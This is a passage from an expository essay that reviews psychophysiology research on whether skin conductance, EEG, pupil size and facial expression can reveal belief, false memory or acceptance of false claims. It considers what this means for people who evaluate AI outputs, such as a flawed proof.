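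The samples were also small, with skin responses from only 21 to 29 people in each condition. Facial muscle activity, which the researchers could measure in 26 to 32 people, did not reliably distinguish uncertainty from truth or deception.

The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis before collecting the data. They had to make choices such as which trials to keep and how to treat extreme values. The two skin comparisons involving uncertainty had p-values of 0.029 and 0.037. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Slightly different choices could have pushed either p-value above that limit.

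The meaning of the middle position is also unclear. If skin conductance tracks the conflict between answer and belief, people should respond more strongly after "probably among the worst" than after "probably among the best". The researchers found no significant difference between the two and combined them. The sample may have been too small to show a difference, or people may have been reacting to the uncertainty itself. *Psychophysiology of False Memories in a Deese-Roediger-McDermott Paradigm with Visual Scenes* (Baioui, Ambach and colleagues, 2012) cites an experiment by Dockree and others in which healthy people's skin responses were related to how uncertain they were during recall.

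Romano Cappi and colleagues suggest that their participants were telling a "partial lie" or deceiving themselves. But an intermediate average could also come from people believing their own "yes" in some trials and not in others. The experiment did not measure what people believed after seeing the verdict, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Random feedback adds to this difficulty, because participants may have distrusted verdicts that did not match how they thought they had done. The researchers relied on spoken comments at the end of the session to check whether the deception had worked. But because the feedback was random, some people who sincerely repeated "certainly among the best" were presumably wrong, and they were in the condition with the smallest skin responses. This fits the sincere-mistake argument only loosely, because the researchers did not analyse the mistaken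 people separately.

### False memories

People can also be sincerely wrong about what they have seen. In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure, participants study lists of related words such as "bed", "pillow" and "sheet". Many later say the list included "sleep", although it did not. Researchers call the missing word a lure.

Baioui and colleagues used pictures instead of words to find out whether bodily signals differ between true and false memories. They analysed data from 58 students, who looked at 13 paintings of everyday scenes. Half the students saw the complete scenes, and the other half saw versions missing one typical object, such as the broom in a cleaning scene. About 27 minutes later, the students looked at pictures of single objects and said whether they had seen them before, while sensors recorded their skin conductance, breathing, heart rate and finger pulse.

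Students who had seen the altered scenes claimed to recognise 39.5 per cent of the missing objects. Their skin responses tended to be smaller for these objects than for objects they correctly recognised, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Because the missing objects might simply have been less memorable, these students were compared with those who had seen the complete scenes. The second group showed no such tendency, and the difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.045).

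Breathing differed between true and false memories, but it differed in the same way among students who really had seen the objects, so the objects themselves must have caused the difference. Heart rate and pulse did not reliably separate true from false memories either.

Baioui and colleagues cautiously suggest that skin conductance may depend more on whether a person has actually seen an object than on whether they believe they have. That would be an exception to the sincere-mistake argument, but the evidence is weak. With four independent signals and no real differences, at least one would reach significance by chance about 19 per cent of the time. In the researchers' favour, their theory had predicted that skin conductance would show the clearest difference.

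Even if the effect is real, a lie detector that looks for large skin responses would not flag false memories, because lying tends to increase these responses, whereas false memories came with smaller ones. Baioui and colleagues cite a doctoral thesis by Amato-Henderson in which a concealed information test was more likely to class people as truthful if they had received misleading information.

Studies of brain activity mostly support the sincere-mistake argument. In a conference poster, *Erroneous classification of false memories as veridical*, Mertens and Allen (2002) combined data from 43 people who had listened to lists of related words. After each list, the participants saw one word they had heard, one lure (a related word that was not on the list) and ten other new words. A program then used the P300 and other EEG features to classify each word as recognised or not. It classified 56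 per cent of the heard words as recognised, 72 per cent of the lures and 5 per cent of the other new words. The program was therefore more likely to detect recognition when people only thought they had heard a word than when they really had.

Allen and Mertens (2009), in *Limitations to the detection of deception*, describe two studies they designed to maximize the chance of detecting any difference between true and false memories. They found very high rates of false recognition and little evidence that brain activity could be used to tell the two apart. The poster also drew on two studies, so these reports may share data. However, Cadavid and Beato (2016), in *Memory Distortion and Its Avoidance*, also report similar EEG patterns for true and false recognition in three components, which they associate with familiarity, recollection and the checking of memories.

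In one exception, *False Memory*, by Miller, Baratta and colleagues, found that the timing of the P300 distinguished true from false recognition, though its size and its distribution across the scalp did not. *The Similarity of Brain Activity Associated with True and False Recognition Memory* reported that EEG patterns for heard words and lures differed when the test presented each type in a separate block, but were more alike when the test mixed them, which is how evaluators usually see right and wrong answers.

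A reliable difference between true and false memories would still have limited use for judging claims. In these experiments, people had seen or heard the things they correctly remembered. Someone evaluating a new proof has usually never seen a correct version, so she has no earlier experience that could produce a different response.

### Two evaluators and a false proof

Suppose an AI system claims that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n, and offers a proof. The formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The claim is false, so the proof must contain an error.

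Marta reads a proof, tries a dozen values and believes it. Tom suspects that one step does not follow, but he is behind schedule and approves the proof anyway. An examiner attaches both to a polygraph and asks, "Do you think it is correct?" Both say yes.

Tom's answer conflicts with what he thinks, so the polygraph has some chance of detecting his lie. Marta believes her answer, so she should be no more likely to fail than someone who has approved a correct proof. If she does fail, perhaps because the question makes her worry about her job, the examiner still learns nothing about the proof. Asking "Is the proof correct?" instead would not help, because she would sincerely say yes.

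Catching Tom hiding doubts about the proof would not show that the proof is wrong either, since he could doubt a correct proof. His doubts would still be a reason to have someone else check it.

Many evaluators will be less certain than Marta. If she were only 70 per cent sure and said yes, the uncertainty experiment suggests that her skin might respond slightly more strongly than if she were certain, but not enough for a single answer to reveal her doubt. It would be simpler to ask her how sure she is, as long as she answers honestly.

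### The bogus pipeline

People may answer more candidly if they think a machine can read their minds, even if it cannot. Jones and Sigall (1971) based a method for studying attitudes on this idea in *The Bogus Pipeline*. They noted that nobody had found valid bodily indicators of "belief and disbelief", but their method did not need any because it relied on the idea that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine".

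In one version, developed by Sigall and Page, a participant first answers a few harmless questions about films and music, and an accomplice secretly copies the answers. The experimenter then attaches electrodes to the participant's forearms and says that the machine detects a person's first, involuntary impulse to turn a wheel towards "agree" or "disagree". He repeats the questions while the accomplice, now in another room, moves the needle to match the earlier answers. He may also invite the participant to try to fool the machine. Once the participant trusts it, the experimenter covers the dial, asks the questions he wants answered, and has the participant guess what the machine will show.

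Sigall and Page tried this on 60 white male students. Half rated how well various traits described "Americans", and half rated the same traits for Black people, on a scale from −3 to +3. Among students who gave ordinary ratings, the average score for "honest" was 0.67 for Black people and −0.27 for Americans. Among students asked to guess the machine's reading, it was −0.33 for Black people and 0.60 for Americans.

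The simplest explanation is that students in the ordinary condition were hiding their prejudices. But Jones and Sigall also suggested that people might rather overstate their prejudice than have the machine expose them as less tolerant than they claimed. Another possibility was that questions about bodily reactions draw out gut feelings rather than the considered opinions people give in answer to ordinary questions. They acknowledged that asking people to be completely candid might have had a similar effect, which the experiments had not tested. In *Where there is ignis, there may be fire*, Jones and Sigall (1973) later defended the method against a critic, arguing that it had definite value in certain settings.

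Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, combined 31 studies and found that the bogus pipeline reliably shifted answers away from socially desirable ones. The effect was larger when people had to guess the machine's output. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley, in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity of Self-Reported Cigarette Smoking*, found that more people described themselves as frequent smokers under a bogus pipeline than in ordinary self-reports. This doesn't prove that they were more honest, but people have little reason to falsely claim to smoke.

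A fake sensor might therefore persuade Tom to admit that he doubts the proof. It would not help with Marta, who believes the proof and would guess that the machine shows this.

The same effect could make a real sensor look better than it is. If evaluators approve fewer wrong answers while wearing sensors, they may have become more candid or careful because they think the equipment will expose them. To separate this effect from any information in the signals, researchers would need a comparison group that wears disconnected sensors but believes they are working.

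## When does a bodily response show that a claim has been taken seriously?

A claim is most likely to affect the body when it predicts something unpleasant for the person who hears it. Someone told "this wire is live" has a reason to worry about touching it only if they believe the claim rather than taking it as a joke. If bodily signals can ever show that a person has taken a claim seriously, they should do so with claims like this.

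### Threats that exist only in words

In an instructed threat experiment, a researcher tells people that they may get an electric shock when they see one signal, such as a blue square, but not when they see another, such as a yellow square. The researcher then shows both squares repeatedly without giving any shocks, so a stronger response to the blue one must come from what the researcher said.

In *A review on the effects of verbal instructions in human fear conditioning*, Mertens, Boddez and colleagues trace the method back to a 1937 experiment by Cook and Harris. They report that words alone, such as a warning that a shock is coming, can raise skin conductance, speed up the heart and strengthen startle reflexes such as the blink at a sudden noise. If the shocks never come, the skin response and the expectation of a shock both fade.

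Phelps and colleagues combined the method with fMRI in *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001). The left amygdala, a small region deep in the brain involved in fear, was more active during the threat signal than during the safe signal. This activity correlated with the fear response in participants' skin conductance.

Being told about a threat can affect people's skin responses about as much as experiencing it. In *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*, Raes, De Houwer and colleagues (2014) told people that a shock would follow either of two signals, but gave shocks after only one. In a later test without shocks, people at first said they were more afraid of the signal that had come with shocks, but their skin responded similarly to both.

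A skin response can even reflect a conclusion that people have worked out for themselves. Mertens and colleagues describe an experiment by Lovibond in which participants read that a shock follows when signals A and B appear together, and also when C and D appear together. They then read that A alone is harmless, which implies that B is dangerous but leaves open whether D is. Participants' skin responded more to B than to D. The instructions had linked both signals to a shock in the same way, so a reflex to the word "shock" would not explain the difference.

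However, the size of a response is a poor guide to how firmly someone believes a threat. According to the same review, people respond more strongly when told that a shock will follow pictures of snakes or spiders than when told the same about birds or butterflies. Anxious people also startle more at a threat signal. In one experiment, a shock repeatedly followed a picture of a man's face. Participants then learned that he raised money for a homeless shelter, which is hardly evidence about the shocks. This news removed the difference between their skin responses to his face and to a safe one, though a second experiment did not repeat the result.

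Instructed threat can also involve false acceptance. If the researcher tells participants to expect a shock but never intends to give one, those who expect it have accepted a false claim, and their skin response shows that they took it seriously. But their skin would respond in the same way if the claim were true. A participant who suspects a bluff may also respond, because even a small chance of a shock is worth worrying about.

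### Why the method does not carry over to dates and code

*Intolerance of uncertainty is associated with heightened responding in the prefrontal cortex* describes a version of the task that did include real shocks. A letter appeared for one second, followed by an eight-second wait and then a small circle for one second. On half the threat trials, a shock came with the circle. Each person saw 18 threat trials and 18 safe ones. Half the participants saw the letters X and O, and the rest saw D and T, in case particular letters affected the results.

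The researchers therefore knew when each person learned that a shock might be coming and how long she would have to wait. They also had a safe signal that differed little from the threat signal except in meaning. Any shock would be given to the participant herself.

Suppose an AI system says that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067, and an evaluator believes it. The battle was in 1066, but the error does her no harm as she reads. The same is true if she approves a line of code that skips the last item in a list. She might get into trouble when someone finds the bug, but believing that the code works stops her from worrying about that. In an instructed threat experiment, by contrast, accepting the claim makes people worry.

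Experiments on claims that carry no personal threat lack most of the advantages of threat experiments. It is less clear when acceptance happens, because someone reading a claim about the eleventh century might read past its date, begin to doubt it two sentences later, and accept it after a second look. There is also no obvious safe signal for comparison. In a threat experiment, a researcher can make X the danger signal for one person and O for another, but cannot so easily assign people's beliefs about the eleventh century. A fair comparison would need a claim that the reader rejects but finds just as familiar, surprising and easy to read.

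### When the body disagrees with stated belief

Even when a claim involves harm, people's bodies sometimes respond as if they believed it, though they say it is false. Marjaana Lindeman and colleagues (2013) asked 16 atheists and 13 religious people to read 36 statements aloud. In some, participants dared God to do terrible things to them or to people close to them. Others were merely offensive, and the rest were neutral. The atheists rated the dares as less unpleasant than the religious participants did, but skin conductance suggested that both groups found them equally stressful.

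The harm described in the dares might have been upsetting in itself, so in a second experiment 19 atheists also read statements that wished for bad things without mentioning God. They reacted more strongly to the dares. Pacific Standard's *Emotional Reactions of Atheists May Reveal Echoes of Belief* reports that Lindeman's team concluded atheists are ambivalent about God because their feelings conflict with their explicit beliefs.

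The first experiment had 16 people in one group and 13 in the other, so it could easily have missed a real difference between atheists and believers. The comparison between dares and wishes is more informative, but it does not show that atheists secretly believe in God. The British Psychological Society suggests that atheists may have been thinking of religious friends or relatives, or may have disliked reading words that imply God is real. Rees (2013), in *Atheists get sweaty when daring god*, points out that asking someone to cause harm differs from wishing for it because a request could lead to action. People might react to the form of a request even if they think nobody is listening.

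In *Implicit voodoo* (2010), Bruce Hood and colleagues found that people's skin responded to the destruction of a photograph of an object they cherished, although the object itself was safe. In later research described by Fundação Bial (2012), people responded emotionally to a video of a beloved object being destroyed, even though they knew the destruction was faked. The researchers concluded that scientifically literate adults implicitly believe in sympathetic magic, the idea that harming a likeness harms the original. They also concluded that networks in the frontal lobes suppress this belief.

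But people can dislike destroying a picture without thinking that doing so harms anything else. Someone asked to cut up a photograph of her late mother would probably feel uncomfortable, even though she could not be worried about her mother's safety.

### The Perruchet effect

The studies with dares and photographs compare what people say with how they react, so a critic can always reply that participants were not candid. The psychologist Pierre Perruchet designed an experiment in which conscious expectation and simple learning should push responses in opposite directions. A tone sounds many times, and an unpleasant event, such as a loud noise, follows it half the time in random order. Participants know these odds.

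After several tones paired with a noise, people tend to think that a tone without the noise is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that random events must soon even out. But simple learning should have the opposite effect, because each pairing strengthens the association between tone and noise, and each tone alone weakens it.

Perruchet, Grégoire and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociating conscious expectancies from automatic-link formation in an electrodermal conditioning paradigm*, calculate the strength of this association, V, with a standard model of learning. For a single tone, with the settings they chose, V changes on each trial by

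ΔV = β(λ − V)

where λ is 1 if the noise occurs and 0 if it does not, and β is the speed of learning, which they set at 0.08 for a tone with noise and 0.06 for a tone alone. If V starts at 0.50, one tone with noise raises it by 0.08 × 0.50, to 0.54. After three in a row it reaches about 0.61, whereas three tones alone would reduce it to about 0.42.

| The last three trials | Conscious expectation of the noise | Strength of the association |
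|---|---|---|
| Tone alone each time | High | 0.42 |
| Tone and noise each time | Low | 0.61 |

In experiments that measure blinking or reaction time, responses usually follow the learned association rather than what the person expects, a pattern called the Perruchet effect. If the effect also occurs in skin conductance, that matters for anyone who wants to use sweat to detect belief, because skin conductance may then reflect what has recently happened to a person more than what she thinks will happen next.

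The skin conductance results conflict. In a 1977 experiment by Williams and Prokasy, responses mostly became less likely after a run of unpleasant events, as they would if they followed expectation. In 2012, McAndrew and colleagues showed people a picture of a brown cylinder, paired with a shock half of the time, and reported the Perruchet effect: skin responses grew over successive shocks while people rated a shock as less and less likely. But Perruchet and colleagues point out that responses after runs with shocks did not differ significantly overall from those after runs without them. The increase appeared only within each type of run.

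Perruchet's team then ran their own experiment with 46 students. In the 23 who heard the noise after half of the tones, skin responses became slightly smaller after runs with the noise (p = 0.051), the opposite of the Perruchet effect. The researchers suspected habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. The other 23 students therefore heard the noises at the same times, but silence replaced every tone that had no noise after it. Because a noise followed every tone they heard, they had no reason to expect a tone without one. Their responses declined even more steeply. When the researchers subtracted this decline from the first group's results, the remaining trend was upward, as expected from the association between tone and noise.

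This subtraction is reasonable only if both groups habituated to the same extent. The noises had the same timing in both groups, but the comparison group could be certain that a noise would follow each tone, and its responses started out larger. The difference in trend remained after a correction for response size (p = 0.014), but the uncorrected response, which is what a sensor records, did not show the effect in this experiment.

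In *Can US sensitization account for the electrodermal variant of the Perruchet effect?*, McAndrew, Weidemann and McLaren (2013) tested the opposite worry, that repeated shocks just make people jumpier. They ran two experiments with 24 people each, removing the cylinder altogether in one and showing it only occasionally in the other. Skin responses no longer grew reliably with successive shocks, which suggests that the earlier increase depended on the link between cylinder and shock.

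They describe their results as strong evidence against the jumpiness explanation, but by their own calculations the data were only about three times as likely if repeated shocks had no such effect as if they did. In her thesis, *An investigation of the Perruchet effect*, McAndrew (2015) concludes more cautiously that researchers cannot dismiss the role of association but have perhaps overstated its strength. So the effect may well exist in skin conductance, but the evidence is too mixed to show that sweating generally departs from conscious expectation.

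### Hidden belief or alief?

There are two common ways to interpret a bodily response that conflicts with a person's stated belief. One is that the response reflects a hidden belief, so part of the atheist thinks that God might answer the dare. Hood's team takes this view of their participants. The other is that the response is automatic and not a belief.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls such a reaction an "alief". An alief is a habitual bundle of impressions, feelings and urges that a situation can set off regardless of what the person believes. One of her examples is a glass walkway high above a canyon. Visitors would not step onto it unless they believed the glass would hold them, but they still tremble.

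If Gendler is right, a person could respond strongly to a claim without accepting it, so a program that counted sweating as acceptance could be wrong. For example, an evaluator might read an AI-generated message saying that someone has broken into her bank account, know that it is part of a test, and sweat anyway.

Ordinary doubt, rather than a hidden belief or an alief, could explain some of these cases. An atheist who is 98 per cent sure that there is no God may feel uneasy about a 2 per cent chance that her dare will kill her family. Researchers could check this by asking participants how sure they are.

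One could separate hidden belief from alief by checking whether the reaction changes when people get new information. A belief that a signal means danger should change when a trustworthy person says that the signal is now safe. In *Human fear conditioning is moderated by stimulus contingency instructions* (2021), people's responses reversed as soon as they were told that the dangerous and safe signals had switched. But Mertens, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *Fear expression and return of fear following threat instruction*, found that later safety information could not completely remove the fear that instructions had caused. Reactions to threats may therefore come partly from belief and partly from something that new information changes less easily.

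Another test is whether the reaction requires awareness. Mertens and colleagues' review describes an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which another image covered the threat signal so quickly that people could hardly notice it. People who had experienced shocks with the signal, or had watched someone else get them, still showed a skin response, but people who had only heard about the danger did not. This suggests that responses to spoken claims depend more on conscious thought than responses learned from experience do.

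Other research on awareness is less clear. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* reports that skin responses differed between a dangerous signal and a safe one in 16 people who could easily tell them apart, but not in 18 who could not. However, the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.094). In *Expression of conditional fear with and without awareness*, Knight, Nguyen and Bandettini (2003) used tones, some too quiet to notice. According to McAndrew and colleagues, skin responses were still larger for the tone that came before an unpleasant noise.

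Researchers could also look at what people do after making the dare. An atheist who secretly feared that she had put her parents in danger should want to call them or take the dare back, while one who only hated saying the words would have no reason to check on anyone. Having atheists dare a character from a novel to do the same harm would also help. If they sweated as much as when they dared God, the reaction would probably come from making the request rather than from a hidden belief in God.

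## Do bodies respond differently to claims people believe and claims they reject?

Most everyday claims, such as those about sea levels or tax rates, pose no immediate threat to the person who believes them, so any bodily difference between believing and rejecting them is likely to be small. Several research groups have looked for a difference by measuring people's physical responses while they judge ordinary claims, headlines and news articles.

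### A sensor on the arm

Two papers describe the most direct experiment on this question. In *Detecting Fake News Belief via Skin and Blood Flow Signals*, Nguyen and Jiang (2025) tried to detect whether people believed a claim and whether they had seen it before. In *Truth and Trust*, Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the same recordings to predict whether the claim was true and, if it was false, whether people had believed it.

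The 28 participants were university students, most of whom were not native speakers of English. They first saw claims about the climate for eight seconds each. Some claims had scientific support, some were sceptical and some were neutral. After 15 minutes of reading and spatial puzzles, the students rated 24 claims from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Some of these were repeats from the first phase and the rest were new, and each claim was a repeat for only some of the students. The students had no internet access, so they had to rely on what they knew.

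Meanwhile, a wearable sensor on the left arm recorded skin conductance and, using PPG, blood volume. The arm is convenient, but the hand is usually a better place to measure psychological sweating, so this was not the best test of skin conductance.

The experiment produced 672 trials (28 × 24). The researchers split the rating scale in the middle and counted the upper half as belief. A rating of 4 therefore counted as belief, the same as a 6, while a 3 counted as disbelief, although someone who chooses 3 or 4 is nearly undecided.

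The researchers cut each recording into one segment per claim and described each segment with numbers, such as its average, its dominant rhythm and how irregular it was. They then trained several kinds of program on about four-fifths of the students and tested them on the rest. The best program for predicting belief used skin conductance alone and was right in 67.83 per cent of trials. It used a simple method called k-nearest neighbours, which here found the 26 training segments most similar to each new one and predicted the majority response among them.

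### Is 68 per cent a good result?

The figure corresponds to 97 correct answers in 143 trials, about as many trials as six students would provide. If every trial were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of true accuracies consistent with this result, would run from about 60 to 75 per cent. But trials from the same student tend to be similar. With a correlation of just 0.1 between them, the 143 trials would contain about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 54 to 82 per cent.

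Judging the result also requires the majority baseline, about which Nguyen and Jiang are inconsistent. They write that students believed the claim in 62.15 per cent of cases, but in one chart caption they describe a slight skew towards disbelief.

The split among the test trials can be worked out from the second paper. For each combination of truth and belief, Nguyen and colleagues report the percentage of trials that the program identified and the percentage of its labels that were correct. These whole numbers best fit the percentages:

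| Claim and judgement | Trials in the test | Trials the program identified | Times the program used this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, believed | 45 | 22 | 63 |
| True, not believed | 33 | 12 | 30 |
| False, believed | 36 | 16 | 46 |
| False, not believed | 29 | 3 | 5 |

These counts are calculated from rounded percentages, and at least one must be slightly off, since the last column adds up to 144 instead of 143. They still indicate that students believed the claim in about 81 of the 143 test trials, so the caption is probably wrong. A program that always answered "believed" would have been right 56.6 per cent of the time in this test. The sensor's accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than that, but less than six points above the 62.15 per cent figure for the whole dataset.

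The first paper's averages fit the same split and give an idea of how the program reached its score. It seems to have answered "believed" in about 123 of the 143 trials, correctly classifying 79 of the 81 claims that students believed but only 18 of the 62 that they rejected. About 18 of its 20 or so "not believed" answers were right. Twenty trials picked at random would have included only about nine rejected claims, so the program had probably picked up a real difference between believed and rejected claims.

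However, the 20 trials could have come mostly from one or two of the six students. If one of them was a sceptic with unusual skin, the program could have been right about that person repeatedly without detecting any physical response to rejecting a claim. The averages cannot show whether this happened.

The researchers tried three programs on each of two signals, and this result was the best of the six. The other five scored between 59.72 and 63.43 per cent. A neural network using blood volume reached 62.22 per cent. By the same kind of arithmetic, it would have scored about the same by always answering "believed".

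Nguyen and colleagues report a similar result for whether claims were true, regardless of what the students believed. Their best program used skin conductance to tell true claims from false ones and was right in 65.73 per cent of trials. About 55 per cent of the claims in the test were true.

### False claims that people believed

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether their programs could detect false acceptance, by having them choose between the four combinations in the table.

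The best program using skin conductance flagged about 46 trials. It correctly identified about 16 of the 36 cases of false acceptance, and the other 30 or so flags were wrong. Flagging 46 trials at random would have found about 12 cases, so the sensor added roughly four.

Across all four combinations, the program was right in 37.06 per cent of trials, compared with 31.5 per cent for always answering "true and believed". A neural network came within half a percentage point of the same score by giving that answer in about 127 of its 134 trials. The best program did worst on false claims that students had rejected, identifying about 3 of 29. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that disbelief in misinformation may have no clear physiological signature, or may look too much like confusion or general scepticism.

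### Reading time

None of the students in the test had been in the training group, but they must have judged many of the same claims. The programs may therefore have been able to use a claim's length as a clue to how students judged it. A long claim takes longer to read, so its segment of the recording is longer, and some of the numbers used to describe a segment, such as those for irregularity and slow rhythms, can depend on its length.

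Suppose nearly everyone believes a 30-word claim and nearly everyone rejects a 10-word one. A program could learn to associate long segments with belief and short ones with disbelief. It would also work on new students, because they would be reading the same two claims, but it would fail on a short claim that people believed.

The same shortcut would be even more useful for predicting whether a claim is true. Students can disagree about whether to believe a claim, but it is equally true or false for every student, so a program that could identify which claim a student was reading could predict its truth without using the student's reaction.

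Nothing shows that the programs did this, but it would be easy to check. Nguyen and colleagues made screen recordings that show how long each student spent on each claim, although they did not use these times in their models. They could train a program on time alone and see whether it does as well as one trained on skin conductance. They could also keep some claims, as well as some students, out of the training data.

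### Familiarity and the illusory truth effect

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen it before. This illusory truth effect occurs with both plausible and implausible statements, even when people know enough to see that a statement is false. Nguyen and Jiang explain that researchers often attribute the effect to fluency, meaning that a repeated statement is easier to process and people mistake this ease for truth. They borrowed their design from an earlier experiment by Jiang and others, in which repetition increased belief in climate-sceptical claims even among people who accepted climate science.

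The programs detected repetition about as accurately as they detected belief. The best one used skin conductance and correctly told repeated claims from new ones in 67.13 per cent of trials, or about 96 of 143. Repeated and new claims were almost equally common, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. Skin conductance therefore improved on guessing by more for repetition than for belief.

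Repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim, so a program that detects familiarity could appear to detect belief. In this dataset, the combination of "repeated" and "not believed" was rare, as one would expect from the illusory truth effect.

But familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole result for belief. Suppose students believed 66 per cent of the repeated claims and 47 per cent of the new ones, which would about match the overall share they believed. A program that identified every repeat correctly, and answered "believed" for repeats and "not believed" for new claims, would be right 59.5 per cent of the time, only three points better than always answering "believed". If it identified repeats with 67 per cent accuracy, it would do worse than that baseline. Repetition would have to affect belief much more strongly to produce a score of 68 per cent.

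Familiarity is still a problem when using such a sensor on evaluators. A wrong answer that has appeared in ten earlier outputs would be just as familiar to an evaluator who rejected it each time as to one who believes it.

### Headlines that people believed or rejected

In an older experiment, skin conductance rose whether people believed false headlines or rejected them. Kirkwood and Minas (2020), in *Approaching Fake News at the Expense of Truth*, showed 26 students 50 news headlines with pictures. The fact-checking website Snopes had rated half of the headlines true and half false. Each headline appeared alone for 15 seconds before the students said whether they believed it. Electrodes on the sole of the left foot measured the average skin conductance level over those 15 seconds.

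The table gives the increases in skin conductance that they estimated for each kind of judgement.

| Headline | Believed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.160 | 0.099 (not significant) |
| False | 0.170 | 0.132 |

The increase was largest for false headlines that students believed, but it was almost as large for true headlines that they believed, so it may not help detect false acceptance. The difference between believed and rejected false headlines was 0.038, which is smaller than the standard error of either estimate (about 0.05).

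Kirkwood and Minas conclude that false news provokes a stronger response than true news. They base this partly on three of the four increases being statistically significant, while the one for rejected true headlines was not. But a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly, and all four changes were increases.

They also measured the part of heart rate variability that follows breathing. It rose when students believed a true headline (p = 0.038) but did not change reliably for the other three kinds of judgement. The full analysis, which also covered social media use and willingness to share the headlines, tested about 40 effects. About two of these would be significant by chance even if none were real, so a single result at p = 0.038 is weak evidence of a real effect.

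Attention might explain why the increases in the table are similar. A headline that grabs people's attention could raise their skin conductance and also make them more likely to take a firm view of it, whether they believe it or reject it.

### Politics predicts belief better than sweat

In *Sad but true*, Halko, Halonen and colleagues (2026) asked whether bodily signals add anything to what an observer could already guess. This preregistered test is stricter than asking whether a program beats chance.

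The researchers wrote 32 pairs of statements in Finnish on divisive topics such as immigration, taxation and climate policy. Each pair had a true version and a false one with a few altered details, and about half of the statements favoured conservative views. The 62 participants each read 32 statements, never both versions from one pair, for ten seconds each. They then rated how trustworthy each statement was from 0 to 100. Sensors recorded their skin conductance and heart rate, and software estimated seven emotions from video of their faces.

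Participants could partly tell true statements from false ones, rating true statements 56.66 on average and false ones 44.59. Their politics also affected their ratings. According to the researchers' model, someone who scored 20 on a 100-point conservatism scale would rate conservative statements about 14 points lower than liberal ones, while someone who scored 60 would rate conservative statements about one point higher.

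The researchers then built two models to predict whether a rating would be above 50. The first used only the truth of the statement, its political slant and the participant's conservatism. The second also used facial expressions, heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance. The first model scored 0.603 and the second 0.593 on the same kind of accuracy index as in the polygraph studies, where guessing scores 0.5.

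The sensors therefore did not improve the predictions, although Halko and colleagues had expected them to and the first model left plenty of room for improvement. The bodily measures in their best model included anger, fear, joy, heart rate and heart rate variability, but not skin conductance, the signal that had worked best in the climate experiment.

The experiment may have missed real differences in some of the signals. Ten seconds is very short for measuring heart rate variability, and the researchers left four people out of the heart and skin analyses because of faulty recordings. They also predicted ratings of trustworthiness, which may differ a little from belief. But the experiment is still better evidence than the climate study, because it had more than twice as many participants and almost three times as many judgements (1,943 compared with 672), and the researchers had committed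 to the comparison in advance.

The comparison also shows how a sensor could seem to detect belief when it is detecting political agreement. If conservative participants frown at liberal statements and also distrust them, a program could learn to predict distrust from frowning. It might then fail on a claim that provokes no political reaction, such as one about chemistry.

### Anger

Halko and colleagues found that people whose faces showed more anger or sadness rated statements as slightly more trustworthy. An increase of one standard deviation in either emotion went with a rise of only 1 to 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. The effect was about the same for true and false statements, so an angry face did not help to identify people who had believed something false.

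Some emotions had much larger effects among the most conservative quarter of participants. For example, the same increase in contempt was associated with a rise of almost ten points. But this group had only 16 people, and the researchers tested several emotions, so some of these results may not appear in a larger sample.

Readers could also be angry for different reasons. Someone who reads that a company hid a vaccine's side effects may be angry at the company because she believes the story, while another reader may be angry at the author because he thinks it is a lie. Even a sensor that detected anger perfectly would give the same reading for both.

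Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, tried to separate emotions that people already have from those that a news story causes. Without using sensors, they asked 422 people to describe their mood over the past few days, rate the accuracy of 24 news items about COVID-19 and report how each item made them feel. An earlier American study had linked most of the feelings it asked about to worse judgements of false news, but Lühring and colleagues found such a link only for feeling jittery and feeling afraid.

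The reactions to individual items were also weak. On a six-point scale where 0 meant no emotion, they averaged 0.65 for false news and 0.52 for real news. If people feel so little about news of a pandemic, their bodies are unlikely to react much to an error in a paragraph about tax law.

### Confidence

A person can be as sure that a claim is false as that it is true. A signal of confidence would therefore rise in both cases, while a signal of belief should differ between them.

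The psychologist Stefano Lasaponara and colleagues showed 28 young adults 324 political and social headlines from social media, half of them false (*Eye of the beholder*, described in Dolan, 2026, *Your eyes reveal how strongly you believe fake news*). Participants judged each headline true or fake and indicated their confidence by betting between 0 and 99 cents of virtual money on their answer. Eye-tracking glasses recorded their pupil size as they read.

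Pupils widened more for headlines that participants went on to judge with high confidence. The widening happened before they answered, so it was not just a reaction to placing a large bet. Dolan's account does not mention a difference between headlines judged true and those judged fake.

Participants then played a game in which they chose between pairs of these headlines to win money. They did not know that one kind of headline won 83 per cent of the time in most rounds. They learned quickly when the winning headlines were ones they had judged true, and did worse when the winners were ones they had judged fake. Their pupils also widened when a reward conflicted with a strong belief, or when feedback contradicted what they had believed.

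At the end, participants could change their original judgements. They rarely did, especially after large bets, and confidence made them less willing to change whether or not they were right. A widening pupil might therefore help identify judgements people will be reluctant to revise. But it would not show whether the person had accepted or rejected the headline, and researchers could measure the same confidence without an eye tracker by asking for a bet.

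Confidence could also explain the results of Kirkwood and Minas's headline experiment. If their students were fairly sure about most headlines, their skin conductance could have risen both for headlines they believed and for those they disbelieved. Kirkwood and Minas did not measure confidence separately, so this is a guess.

### Effort

Some claims are harder to read than others, and this affects the body before people decide whether to believe them. In *Which linguistic cues make people fall for fake news?*, Lutz, Adam and colleagues (2023) had 42 students read 20 real and 20 fake news articles, and got usable data from 40 of the students. The students rated each headline, then read the article and said whether it was real or fake, earning €0.50 for each correct answer. They were right 73.47 per cent of the time.

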